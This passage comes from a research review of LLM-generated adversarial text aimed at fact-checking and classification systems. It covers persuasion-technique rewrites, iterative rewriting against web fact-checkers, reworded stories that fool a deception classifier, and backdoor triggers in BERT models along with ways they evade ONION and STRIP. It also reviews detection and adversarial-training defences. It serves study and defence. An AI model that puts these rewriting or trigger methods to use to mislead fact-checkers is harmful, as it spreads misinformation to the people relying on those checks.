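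Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, used no feedback. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the definition of a persuasion technique, such as an appeal to popularity, and told it to rewrite a claim using that technique without changing the claim's facts. They did this for 23 techniques, producing 23 versions of every claim.

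In the fourth study, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, people and Meta's Llama 3.3 reworded personal stories to fool a classifier that detects lies. Both received the classifier's predicted label and confidence after each attempt.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) shows that an attacker can also condition on the desired response, using a model that jointly models prompts and responses.

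### Attacks on fact-checkers that search the web

Bethany and colleagues attacked four fact-checking systems with 500 political claims that the website PolitiFact had already checked. The table shows how often each attack produced a wrong answer while passing the checks on meaning and readability:

| Attack | ICL | Verifact | Perplexity | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best word- or character-editing attack | 3.90% | 2.18% | 1.16% | 26.56% |
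| Rewriting with fixed instructions | 20.11% | 35.92% | 14.55% | 95.02% |
| Instructions revised after the last attempt | 25.00% | 39.56% | 18.14% | 93.05% |
| Instructions revised from all attempts | 30.35% | 40.34% | 19.95% | 97.02% |

These percentages seem to be shares of the claims that each system labelled correctly before the attack. Perplexity's 19.95%, for example, matches 86 of 431 claims. ClaimBuster is an older system that looks for matching words. The researchers counted its "not enough info" answers as errors, so its 97.02% largely reflects failed searches.

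The editing attacks were at a disadvantage because they need confidence scores, which the four systems don't provide. The researchers therefore ran them against a stand-in classifier and tried the resulting texts on the real systems, whereas rewriting was run directly against those systems. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gap between the two approaches comes from better writing.

The other three rows give a fairer comparison, because each version had up to ten attempts at the real system. Using all earlier attempts to revise the instructions added 2 to 10 percentage points, so most of the success came from rewriting and trying again without analyzing what had gone wrong.

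Some of it may even have come from trying again alone. A system that searches the web can give different answers to the same claim on different occasions. If it had a 3% chance of answering an unchanged claim wrongly each time, ten attempts would produce at least one error for

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

of claims. Submitting each original claim ten times would show how large this effect is.

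Ou and colleagues avoided the problem on their final targets by not using those targets while writing the claims. Their 1,642 claims came from MOCHEG, a fact-checking dataset, and were split almost evenly between true and false. The last column shows the best of four attacks that change spelling or characters.

| Fact-checker | Accuracy, original claims | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | Best spelling attack |
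|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in used for writing | 90.5% | 57.4% | 36.6% | – |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 12.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 8.9% |

The claims transferred well, and LEMMA's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. However, the stand-in's original accuracy of 90.5% partly reflects how it was tested. Ou and colleagues point out that its web search often finds an article containing the exact claim and a published verdict. A reworded claim may no longer lead to that article. The system still failed, but it may have failed because it couldn't find the verdict rather than because it reasoned badly. The same could have happened with the PolitiFact claims.

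### Did the rewrites keep their labels?

Leite and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. An annotator labeled 690 rewritten claims, 30 for each of 23 techniques, after reading each one with its evidence but without seeing the original claim. On average, about 73% of the rewrites kept their label, but the rate ranged from 96.67% for repetition to 6.67% for appeals to fear, which add warnings that the evidence can't confirm.

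The researchers dropped the eight techniques that kept the original label in 80% of cases or fewer. Among rewrites using the other 15, 90.22% kept the original label, 8.22% became impossible to verify and 1.56% reversed the label. The 90.22% is probably a little too high because the researchers chose the techniques using the same sample.

Only about 60% of the GPT-2 claims in Atanasova and colleagues' study matched their intended labels. But GPT-2 had the much harder task of writing a new claim from evidence, while Qwen rewrote a claim with a known label. Every request told Qwen to leave the facts unchanged, but the human check found that with some techniques it usually changed them anyway.

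With 90% fidelity, the attack's effect is too large to be label noise. When RoBERTa, one of the attacked classifiers, had the correct evidence, its accuracy on FEVER fell from 94.3% to 76.4% for a randomly chosen technique. Even if every rewrite with a changed label counted as an error, the error rate on valid claims would be

$$\frac{0.236 - 0.098}{0.902} \approx 15.3\%$$

compared with 5.7% on the original claims. Leite and colleagues also had Qwen paraphrase the claims neutrally, and accuracy fell only to 91.2%. Generated text therefore caused little of the drop by itself.

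The study's most dramatic result may partly reflect rewrites that changed a claim's meaning. An attacker who tried all 15 versions of each claim and kept the most damaging one reduced RoBERTa's accuracy to 16.4%. If each version independently had a 9.8% chance of no longer fitting its original label, 79% of claims would have at least one such version. The attacker tends to favour these versions because it picks the one that moves the classifier furthest towards the opposite label. The annotator labelled a random sample rather than the versions this attacker would choose.

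Two of the published examples show how hard the labels can be to judge. One false claim was that the Malaysian plover's eggs take 50 days to incubate, when the evidence gives about 30. Qwen changed the figure to "approximately one and a half months", which is still false, but it also replaced the bird's name with "the species", so a reader without the evidence couldn't tell which bird the claim was about. In the other example, the original claim was that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record. FEVER labels this false, but the evidence printed beside the claim supports it. The attack changed the classifier's answer to true, which was correct.

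Ou and colleagues tested whether a check during rewriting improves validity. Their program required a high similarity score and required the original claim and the rewrite to entail each other, as judged by a natural language inference model. Requiring entailment in both directions protects the labels of both true and false claims.

| | Fact-checker changed its answer | Change counted as a valid success | Share of changes that were valid |
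|---|---|---|---|
| With the check during rewriting | 42.1% | 36.6% | 87% |
| Without it | 43.3% | 23.1% | 53% |

The check hardly affected how often the answer changed, but it greatly increased the share of valid changes. Ren and colleagues' per-class networks had a similar effect on generated film reviews. Some of the improvement may come from circular evaluation, though, because the same kinds of scores guided the rewriting and helped determine which changes counted as valid.

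The final rule was also looser, accepting a rewrite with a lower similarity score as long as the inference model found no contradiction. For example, "The Halden Bridge, a steel bridge, opened in 1931" doesn't contradict the original claim, but it adds a detail that isn't in the evidence. People therefore checked the rewrites that met only the looser rule. Ou and colleagues don't report how many people took part, how often they agreed or how many rewrites they rejected.

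Bethany and colleagues checked every successful rewrite automatically, using two similarity scores, a GPT-4o judgement on whether the main assertion had changed, and a GPT-4o-mini judgement on readability. Three people helped set the thresholds for the similarity scores by comparing 200 pairs of texts. Their agreement on meaning was 0.61 (Fleiss's kappa). The three did not read the successful attacks, which the researchers list as a limitation.

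That omission matters because the successful rewrites used more words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Suppose the Halden Bridge opened in 1931, but a local newspaper printed 1950. A careful reader would label "The Halden Bridge opened in 1950" false and "The Halden Bridge reportedly opened in 1950" true, but GPT-4o may consider the main assertion unchanged.

The evidence for fluency is stronger, but it depends on the measure. GPT-4o's successful rewrites were more predictable to a language model than the original claims, with average perplexity falling from 207 to between 73 and 111, depending on the fact-checker. But they were also harder for people to read. They were 28% to 54% longer, and their reading level rose from roughly that of a 13-year-old to that of a college student.

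### Instructions that work in only one direction

An instruction can state the target label without giving the attacker much control over the label the classifier assigns. The clearest case is in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, which uses a fine-tuned ModernBERT to classify whether the writer of a story experienced the events or made them up. The classifier was right about 78% of the time on its test data. The attackers worked only on stories that it had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence.

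| Attacker | Made-up stories that passed as true | True stories that passed as made up |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama, asked only to paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

Llama was far better than people at making invented stories look true to the classifier, and almost useless at making true stories look invented. The last row helps explain the difference. Plain paraphrasing, with no mention of lies, already made many invented stories look true, and the instruction to deceive the classifier added 18 percentage points. For true stories, the instruction wasn't enough to overcome the effect of Llama's own style.

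Llama made much the same changes whichever label the researchers requested. Its rewrites scored higher on a measure of detail associated with real memories and contained fewer words about thinking. People raised or lowered each measure depending on the goal. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were also better at making lies look true than the reverse, though the difference was smaller for Qwen.

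The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful and honest leaves them with a poor grasp of how deceptive writing sounds. The classifier may also be part of the explanation. Its accuracy was only 51% to 59% on four other collections of true and deceptive texts, so much of what it learned seems specific to its training data. Llama may simply write in a style that is associated with true stories in that data. Repeating the attack on classifiers trained on other data would help separate these explanations.

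Rewording a factual claim can change its label, but the label here is whether the writer experienced the event, which doesn't depend on the wording. A rewrite can still change the story, so the researchers had 349 people judge whether each rewrite followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. Llama's rewrites did as well as the originals, but such a summary omits most of a story's details, so the test can't detect their loss. In one published example, Llama dropped a remark about ignoring diets and the time at which the writer picked up a niece. The human rewrite kept both.

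Fact-checkers with access to evidence showed a different asymmetry, in that attacks made them reject true claims more often than accept false ones. In Leite and colleagues' study, a random persuasion technique made RoBERTa accept 7.0% of the false FEVER claims it had previously rejected and reject 39.2% of the true claims it had previously accepted. Universal triggers had shown the same pattern. Without the evidence, the figures for persuasion were 30.6% for false claims and 21.7% for true ones.

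The systems that Ou and colleagues attacked also differed in which claims they misjudged more often. If the "positive" claims are the true ones, the stand-in's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 40.1% on true claims, but only from about 96% to 75% on false ones. Under attack, LEMMA recognised 79.6% of true claims but only about 23% of false ones. A single success rate doesn't show this difference, which matters because someone spreading misinformation needs false claims to pass as true.

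### Fine-tuned and instructed generators compared

| Attack | Access needed | Queries per example | How people checked the true label | Does one trigger serve many inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Black-box | None to write a claim | Two linguists labelled the claims | No |
| GPT-2 with universal triggers | White-box, to find the triggers | None once the triggers are known | Two annotators labelled all 312 claims, and a third settled disagreements | Yes |
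| DECEIVE-AFC | A stand-in; only the finished claim goes to the target | Up to 10 rounds with the stand-in | They checked only borderline rewrites | No |
| Persuasion techniques | None for a random technique; confidence scores for the worst case | None, or 15 for the worst case | An annotator labelled a sample of 690 | A technique does, but its wording changes |
| Rewriting with two agents | The target's true-or-false answers | Up to 10 | They compared 200 pairs to set limits, but read no successful attacks | No |
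| Rewording stories | The target's label and confidence | Up to 10 | 349 people compared rewrites with summaries | No |

An instruction-following model makes an attack easier to start because the attacker doesn't have to train a model. Bethany and colleagues' method took 45 to 90 seconds and cost about $0.30 to $0.50 per claim. The attacker spends that time and money again for every new claim, while a universal trigger can be reused without querying the classifier.

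The column on human checks shows less progress. Researchers using GPT-2 had people label every claim in their evaluation, partly because the generators made so many mistakes. The newer studies produce more text and check much of it automatically. Their generators probably preserve labels better, since they start from a labelled claim and are told to keep its meaning. But only the persuasion study measured this directly, by having annotators judge claims against evidence without seeing the original claim.

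### What is lost without a trigger search

A universal trigger that fools a classifier also points to the cause of the error, as "cats" did for a classifier trained on SNLI. A rewrite from an instruction-following model needs to work on only one claim, and it changes vocabulary, word order and length at once, so its success doesn't show which change mattered.

Bethany and colleagues afterwards compared the successful rewrites with the original claims and found that the rewrites were longer, with more hedging, harder language and different sentence structures. These differences may only reflect how GPT-4o writes, in which case the failed rewrites would have them too. Comparing successful rewrites with failed ones would be more informative. The researchers acknowledge that the patterns they found are only correlations.

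In a test of one possible cause, GPT-4o simplified each attack before the fact-checker processed it. Simplification reduced the attack success rate from 30.35% to 10.57% on ICL and from 19.95% to 10.43% on Perplexity. Complex language may therefore contribute to the attacks' success, but GPT-4o was also told to remove ambiguous qualifiers, so the result doesn't separate the effect of complexity from that of hedging.

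A fixed instruction applied to many claims recovers more of the lost information. For five of the persuasion techniques, the table shows how often false claims passed as true when RoBERTa had the correct evidence. It also shows how far the technique reduced the share of correct evidence pages among the first five results of a keyword search:

| Technique | False claims accepted, FEVER | False claims accepted, FEVEROUS | Loss in search, FEVER | Loss in search, FEVEROUS |
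|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 38% | 15% | 53 points | 56 points |
| Repetition | 25% | 10% | 9 points | 3 points |
| Slogan | 7% | 18% | 29 points | 29 points |
| Emotional language | 4% | 3% | 14 points | 4 points |
| Unrelated topic | 1% | 1% | 14 points | 9 points |

FEVEROUS is a related dataset with longer claims and more evidence, including tables. On both datasets, vague wording harms search and classification, while repetition mainly affects the classifier. The drop in accuracy doesn't seem to come from Qwen's style, because Llama-3-8B lowered overall accuracy on FEVEROUS to 72.7%, compared with 72.6% for Qwen.

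"Vague wording" is still less precise than a trigger word. It includes replacing a number, a holiday or a species with something more general, and the classifier may be sensitive to only some of these changes. Researchers could find out which ones matter by undoing the changes in a successful rewrite one at a time and testing each version. For a commercial fact-checker whose gradients are hidden, this may be the closest available substitute for a trigger search.

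## Can generated attacks be detected, or used to train better classifiers?

A filter that looks for improbable words can find many of the triggers that an attacker inserts into a text, but a sentence written entirely by a language model contains far fewer such words. Training a classifier on generated attacks can make it far more accurate on further attacks from the same generator. There is less evidence that this training helps against other attacks, and wrong labels in the generated texts can make the classifier worse.

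### Deleting improbable words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed the standard filter of this kind to protect classifiers that may contain a backdoor. ONION processes each text before the classifier receives it:

1. GPT-2 computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text.
2. The program removes one word $w_i$ and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. It does this for every word in turn.
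3. It gives each word the suspicion score $f_i = p_0 - p_i$, which is high if the text becomes more probable without the word.
4. It deletes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

Suppose the text is "The Halden Bridge opened cf in 1931", where "cf" is the trigger, and its perplexity is 210. The other numbers are also invented:

| Word removed | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
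|---|---|---|
| cf | 60 | 150 |
| Halden | 165 | 45 |
| opened | 230 | −20 |

The program deletes only "cf" with a threshold of 100, but with a threshold of 0 it also deletes "Halden", so a fact-checker can no longer tell which bridge the claim is about.

Ordinary claims vary so much in perplexity that one extra word hardly stands out. ONION avoids this problem by comparing each text with a shortened copy of itself. In a test on film reviews with one rare word as the trigger, it deleted the trigger from 690 of 912 texts. The attack succeeded on every text where the trigger remained and on 18% of those where it had been deleted.

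ONION can mistake rare but harmless words for triggers. In the published examples, the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 and the ordinary word "soccer" scored 86.90, so no threshold could remove the first and keep the second. ONION deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean review, although 71% of the reviews lost none. Across all the experiments, accuracy on clean texts fell by an average of 0.99 points.

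In Qi and colleagues' results, the classifier correctly labeled about 90% of the reviews with no deleted words but only about 82% of those with at least one. Qi and colleagues nevertheless see no link between the number of deleted words and accuracy. Reviews with rare words may have been harder to classify even before the deletions, so the deletions may not explain the whole gap.

Deleting words is riskier in fact-checking, where removing a "not" or a year can reverse a claim's label. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses the change in perplexity to flag the whole text instead. A fact-checking service could then send the flagged claims to a person.

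### When the trigger is a whole sentence

Qi and colleagues also tested a backdoor whose trigger was a fixed sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie". Before filtering, both kinds of trigger worked every time on BERT. This is how often they still worked afterwards:

| Dataset | Rare words | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 40.3% | 75.6% |
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 52.7% | 58.7% |
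| AG News (news topics) | 52.3% | 36.6% |

On film reviews, the sentence attack withstood the filter better than the rare-word attack, which inserted only one word. On AG News, the rare-word attack inserted five words, which gave it more chances to get one past the filter. Lowering the threshold to zero on the film reviews cut the rare-word attack's success rate to 15.6%, but the sentence attack still succeeded 75.6% of the time. Each word in the sentence fits with its neighbours, so removing one at a time seldom lowers the perplexity much. The lower threshold also raised the average loss of accuracy on clean reviews from about 1.4 to 2.15 points.

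A person wrote that sentence, and the attack inserted it without regard to the surrounding text. A generated sentence that fits its context should be even harder to detect. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and name the GPT-2 sentences of Zhang and colleagues as a likely weak point, but did not test them.

Zhang and colleagues tested their sentences against STRIP, a defence that examines the classifier's behaviour rather than the text's fluency. The program deletes about half the words of an incoming text at random and inserts the rest into a clean text. If the classifier remains unusually confident about the mixture, a trigger may be controlling its answer. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of clean comments would cause a false alarm. The table averages their six toxicity tests for each model, with the range in brackets:

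| Attacked model | Generated sentences caught | Randomly inserted words caught |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46% (6–71%) | 83% (66–95%) |
| XLNet | 52% (39–67%) | 45% (21–67%) |

Generated sentences were much harder to catch on BERT but not on XLNet, another pretrained language model. This is possibly because BERT's backdoor had learned to respond to the generated sentence as a whole, and STRIP breaks that sentence up when it deletes half the words. False alarms would also be a serious problem in practice. If 10 of 10,000 comments were attacks, a detector with BERT's average rate would catch about five attacks and flag 500 legitimate comments.

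Generated sentences also made it harder to find trigger words by searching the model itself. Zhang and colleagues used gradients to look for a word that pushes clean texts towards the target label. For noun-and-verb triggers in BERT, the ten closest matches included a real trigger word in 75% of cases with random insertion, but in only 19% with generated sentences.

Newer backdoor attacks can be almost unaffected by ONION. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), an attack called CBA succeeded in 26% to 50% of cases on AG News after filtering, depending on the attacked model. Two others, Sleeper and Paraesthesia, still succeeded in 98% to 100%, so ONION's performance against one kind of trigger is weak evidence of how it will perform against another.

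Generated claims pose a further problem because they have no clean original to restore. If the program deletes "already" from GPT-2's claim about van 't Hoff's Nobel Prize, GPT-2 still wrote the rest of the claim. If it deletes "not" from a claim that the Halden Bridge had not yet opened in 1930, it damages a true statement.

### Recognising machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Many look for text to which a language model assigns unusually high probability, whereas ONION looks for improbable words. These detectors could expose some recent attacks, because ChatGPT's rewritten film reviews and GPT-4o's rewritten political claims both had much lower average perplexity than the human originals. A filter that removes improbable text would be more likely to keep these attacks than the originals.

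The difference in averages may not be enough to classify a single claim. A FEVER claim often has only about ten words, which gives a detector little to measure, and an attacker can keep rewriting a claim until it passes. A detector also can't distinguish an attack from an honest claim that someone asked a chatbot to polish. Knowing that a model wrote a text may be a reason to check it more carefully, but it doesn't show that the text is false or that a classifier will misclassify it.

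### Why wrong labels do more harm in training

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to a classifier's training data with their correct labels. Generated examples usually get their intended label, because people would otherwise have to read every one to label it.

A mislabelled text in a test set distorts a score, which researchers can correct later by relabelling the text, but the same text in training data changes the classifier itself. Suppose the training data include "The Halden Bridge had not yet opened in 1940" with the label SUPPORTS, and the classifier had correctly labelled this claim REFUTES. Training on the wrong label pushes the classifier to ignore either "not" or the year.

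Choosing only the texts that fool the classifier makes the problem worse. In the earlier film-review example, two thirds of the reviews that appeared to fool the classifier had the wrong label, so training on them would mostly teach it wrong labels. This share would be larger for a more accurate classifier, because it would make fewer real errors.

Arockiaraj and colleagues' retraining on sentiment triggers may have had this problem too.

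*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) describes noisy labels as the main challenge in controlled adversarial text generation. Its generator imitates attacks written by people, while an attribute classifier steers the text towards the correct label, as in PPLM. That classifier must recognise the correct label of a text that is meant to be misclassified. According to the paper, a simple linear classifier, of the kind PPLM can use, would probably fail at this.

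### Changing the product but not the opinion

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *CAT-Gen*, tried to protect the label by changing something that should have no effect on it. They attacked a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews by changing the product category, so that praise for a knife might become praise for a phone case. Their generator is a pair of recurrent networks, and its condition is the original review plus a new category. It works in three stages:

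1. The generator learns to reproduce a review from its text and category.
2. A category classifier guides further training, until the generator can turn the review into one for a different kind of product.
3. The program tries the other categories and keeps the one that gives the sentiment classifier the highest loss.

If $y$ is the original sentiment and $x_{a'}$ is the review rewritten for category $a'$, the third stage chooses

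$$a^* = \arg\max_{a' \neq a} \left[-\log p(y \mid x_{a'})\right]$$

Wang and colleagues assume that a generated review keeps the sentiment of the original. In one example, the original reviewer had used an "amazing knife" for a long time and replaced it only because they were bored with having the same old one. The generated review praises an "amazing case" but adds "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle". Most readers would probably still call this positive, though the original mentioned no "problem". The search favours such additions because they make the classifier more likely to label the review negative.

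The researchers then added successful attacks to the training data and tested the retrained classifier on 1,000 others. Morris and colleagues examined the word-substitution attacks TextFooler and GeneticAttack.

| Added to the training data | Ordinary reviews | TextFooler attacks | GeneticAttack attacks | CAT-Gen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| TextFooler attacks | 92.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 52.7% |
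| GeneticAttack attacks | 92.2% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 51.2% |
| CAT-Gen attacks | 92.4% | 84.4% | 83.4% | 92.5% |

Every test attack had fooled the original classifier, so its accuracy on them was zero. The "Nothing" row apparently shows the same kind of classifier trained again without any attacks. That classifier correctly labeled half of the CAT-Gen attacks and more than 80% of the others, so many attacks had depended on quirks of one training run.

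Training the classifier on CAT-Gen attacks raised its accuracy on new CAT-Gen attacks by 43 points without reducing its accuracy on ordinary reviews. But the training made almost no difference against two other attack methods. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points on TextFooler attacks and rose by 0.5 points on GeneticAttack attacks.

Even the 43-point gain may have come from the classifier learning to judge sentiment without relying on the product, or from it learning patterns in CAT-Gen's text, including any labeling errors. Either would raise accuracy on new CAT-Gen reviews, so people would have to relabel those reviews to determine which happened.

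### Repairing fact-checkers in FEVER 2.0

After the breakers attacked the fact-checkers in FEVER 2.0, teams could use the adversarial claims to repair their systems. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues report in *The FEVER2.0 Shared Task* that one team did so, and that its new system had a higher FEVER score and resilience than its first.

Resilience is the counterpart of potency, and both measures come from *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. It is a fact-checker's average FEVER score on the breakers' claims, giving more weight to breakers with a higher correct rate. Suppose a fact-checker scores 40% against a breaker whose correct rate is 80%, and 10% against one whose correct rate is 40%. Its resilience is

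$$\frac{0.8 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 10}{0.8 + 0.4} = 30\%$$

while the plain average is 25%. Bad claims therefore do less to the score, but they still affect it.

The repair shows that a fact-checker can improve on adversarial claims without losing performance on ordinary ones. But this is only one system, and its builders could study the breakers' claims before repairing it, so its higher resilience is not evidence that it would be robust to a new breaker.

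Defences for fact-checkers often target particular attacks. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a system by Hidey and colleagues that covers seven kinds of adversarial claim. One component reranks documents for claims that combine several facts, and another handles reasoning about dates. Only 13 of the 53 attacks in the survey had a defence. GEM's mixed facts and the GPT-2 claims with universal triggers were among those without one.

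The survey also describes CrossAug, which trains a fact-checker on generated negative claims and edited evidence. On claim-evidence pairs that people wrote to remove FEVER's biases, CrossAug did better than reducing the weight of biased training examples. This is better evidence of general improvement than a test on CrossAug's own output would be.

### Choosing which failures to train on

The newest of these studies uses an instruction-following model to write the training examples. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, started with a RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI. In each round, their program does the following:

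1. It retrieves labelled examples similar to a premise, usually two for each label.
2. Llama 4 Scout writes new hypotheses for the premise and a stated label.
3. The program keeps the hypotheses that RoBERTa misclassifies.
4. Three other language models judge the label, and the program discards any hypothesis on which they don't all agree with the intended label.
5. It groups the remaining failures by similarity, so that one group might contain errors about negation and another errors about numbers.
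6. A small network chooses which groups to use, and RoBERTa trains on them together with original SNLI examples.

The small network learns from the result of each round. Its reward is

$$G = \Delta_{\text{robust}} - \beta_f\, \Delta_{\text{forget}} - \beta_c\, \Delta_{\text{cost}}$$

The first term is the gain in accuracy on a robustness validation set, the second is any drop in accuracy on ordinary validation examples, and the third is the amount of adversarial data used, as a share of the budget. The network therefore learns which existing failures are worth training on, rather than instructing Llama to write a particular kind of failure.

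Kazoom and colleagues tested the result on SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI. MultiNLI covers genres of text that SNLI doesn't, and ANLI consists of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. GNLI is a set of about 685,000 generated examples that don't target a particular classifier's weaknesses.

| Test set | Before | Trained on GNLI | Full method | Without the label judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.48% | 89.42% | 92.60% | 91.68% |
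| ANLI | 75.04% | 77.07% | 80.95% | 78.91% |
| MultiNLI | 54.67% | 57.61% | 71.99% | 70.02% |

Accuracy rose on both ordinary and adversarial examples. The method did better than GNLI with far less data, since only about 6,000 to 6,600 hypotheses from each main retrieval method passed the checks.

RoBERTa's 17-point gain on MultiNLI is probably not typical. It started at 54.67%, the lowest score of the five models in the study. The other four started at 62% to 68% and gained only about 5 points. RoBERTa also started with a higher score on ANLI than on MultiNLI, which is odd because ANLI is meant to be difficult. The paper's results for training on paraphrases are inconsistent as well, with SNLI accuracy at 84.73% in one table and 90.72% in another.

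The label judges often disagreed. One judge alone accepted 16,147 hypotheses, but all three accepted only 6,438. Removing the judges lowered scores by 0.9 points on SNLI and about 2 points on the other two test sets, so checking the labels helped. Training without the judges still worked fairly well, which suggests that they rejected many correct labels along with the wrong ones. The researchers used no new human labels, so mistakes that all three judges share could remain in the training data.

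Kazoom and colleagues also report a FEVER score of 79.86% with a larger RoBERTa, compared with 77.70% for the best earlier system they list. That test uses ordinary FEVER claims, so it doesn't show how well the fact-checker would resist generated attacks. The systems also differ in more than their training data.

ANLI tests robustness to a new source of attacks, because people wrote its examples and Llama wrote the training data. The 5.9-point gain is therefore more informative than a gain on more Llama hypotheses would be, though it is less informative if the robustness validation set also came from ANLI. Kazoom and colleagues leave varying the generator to future work. They could test robustness to a new generator by attacking the retrained classifier with hypotheses from a different language model and having people label those hypotheses.
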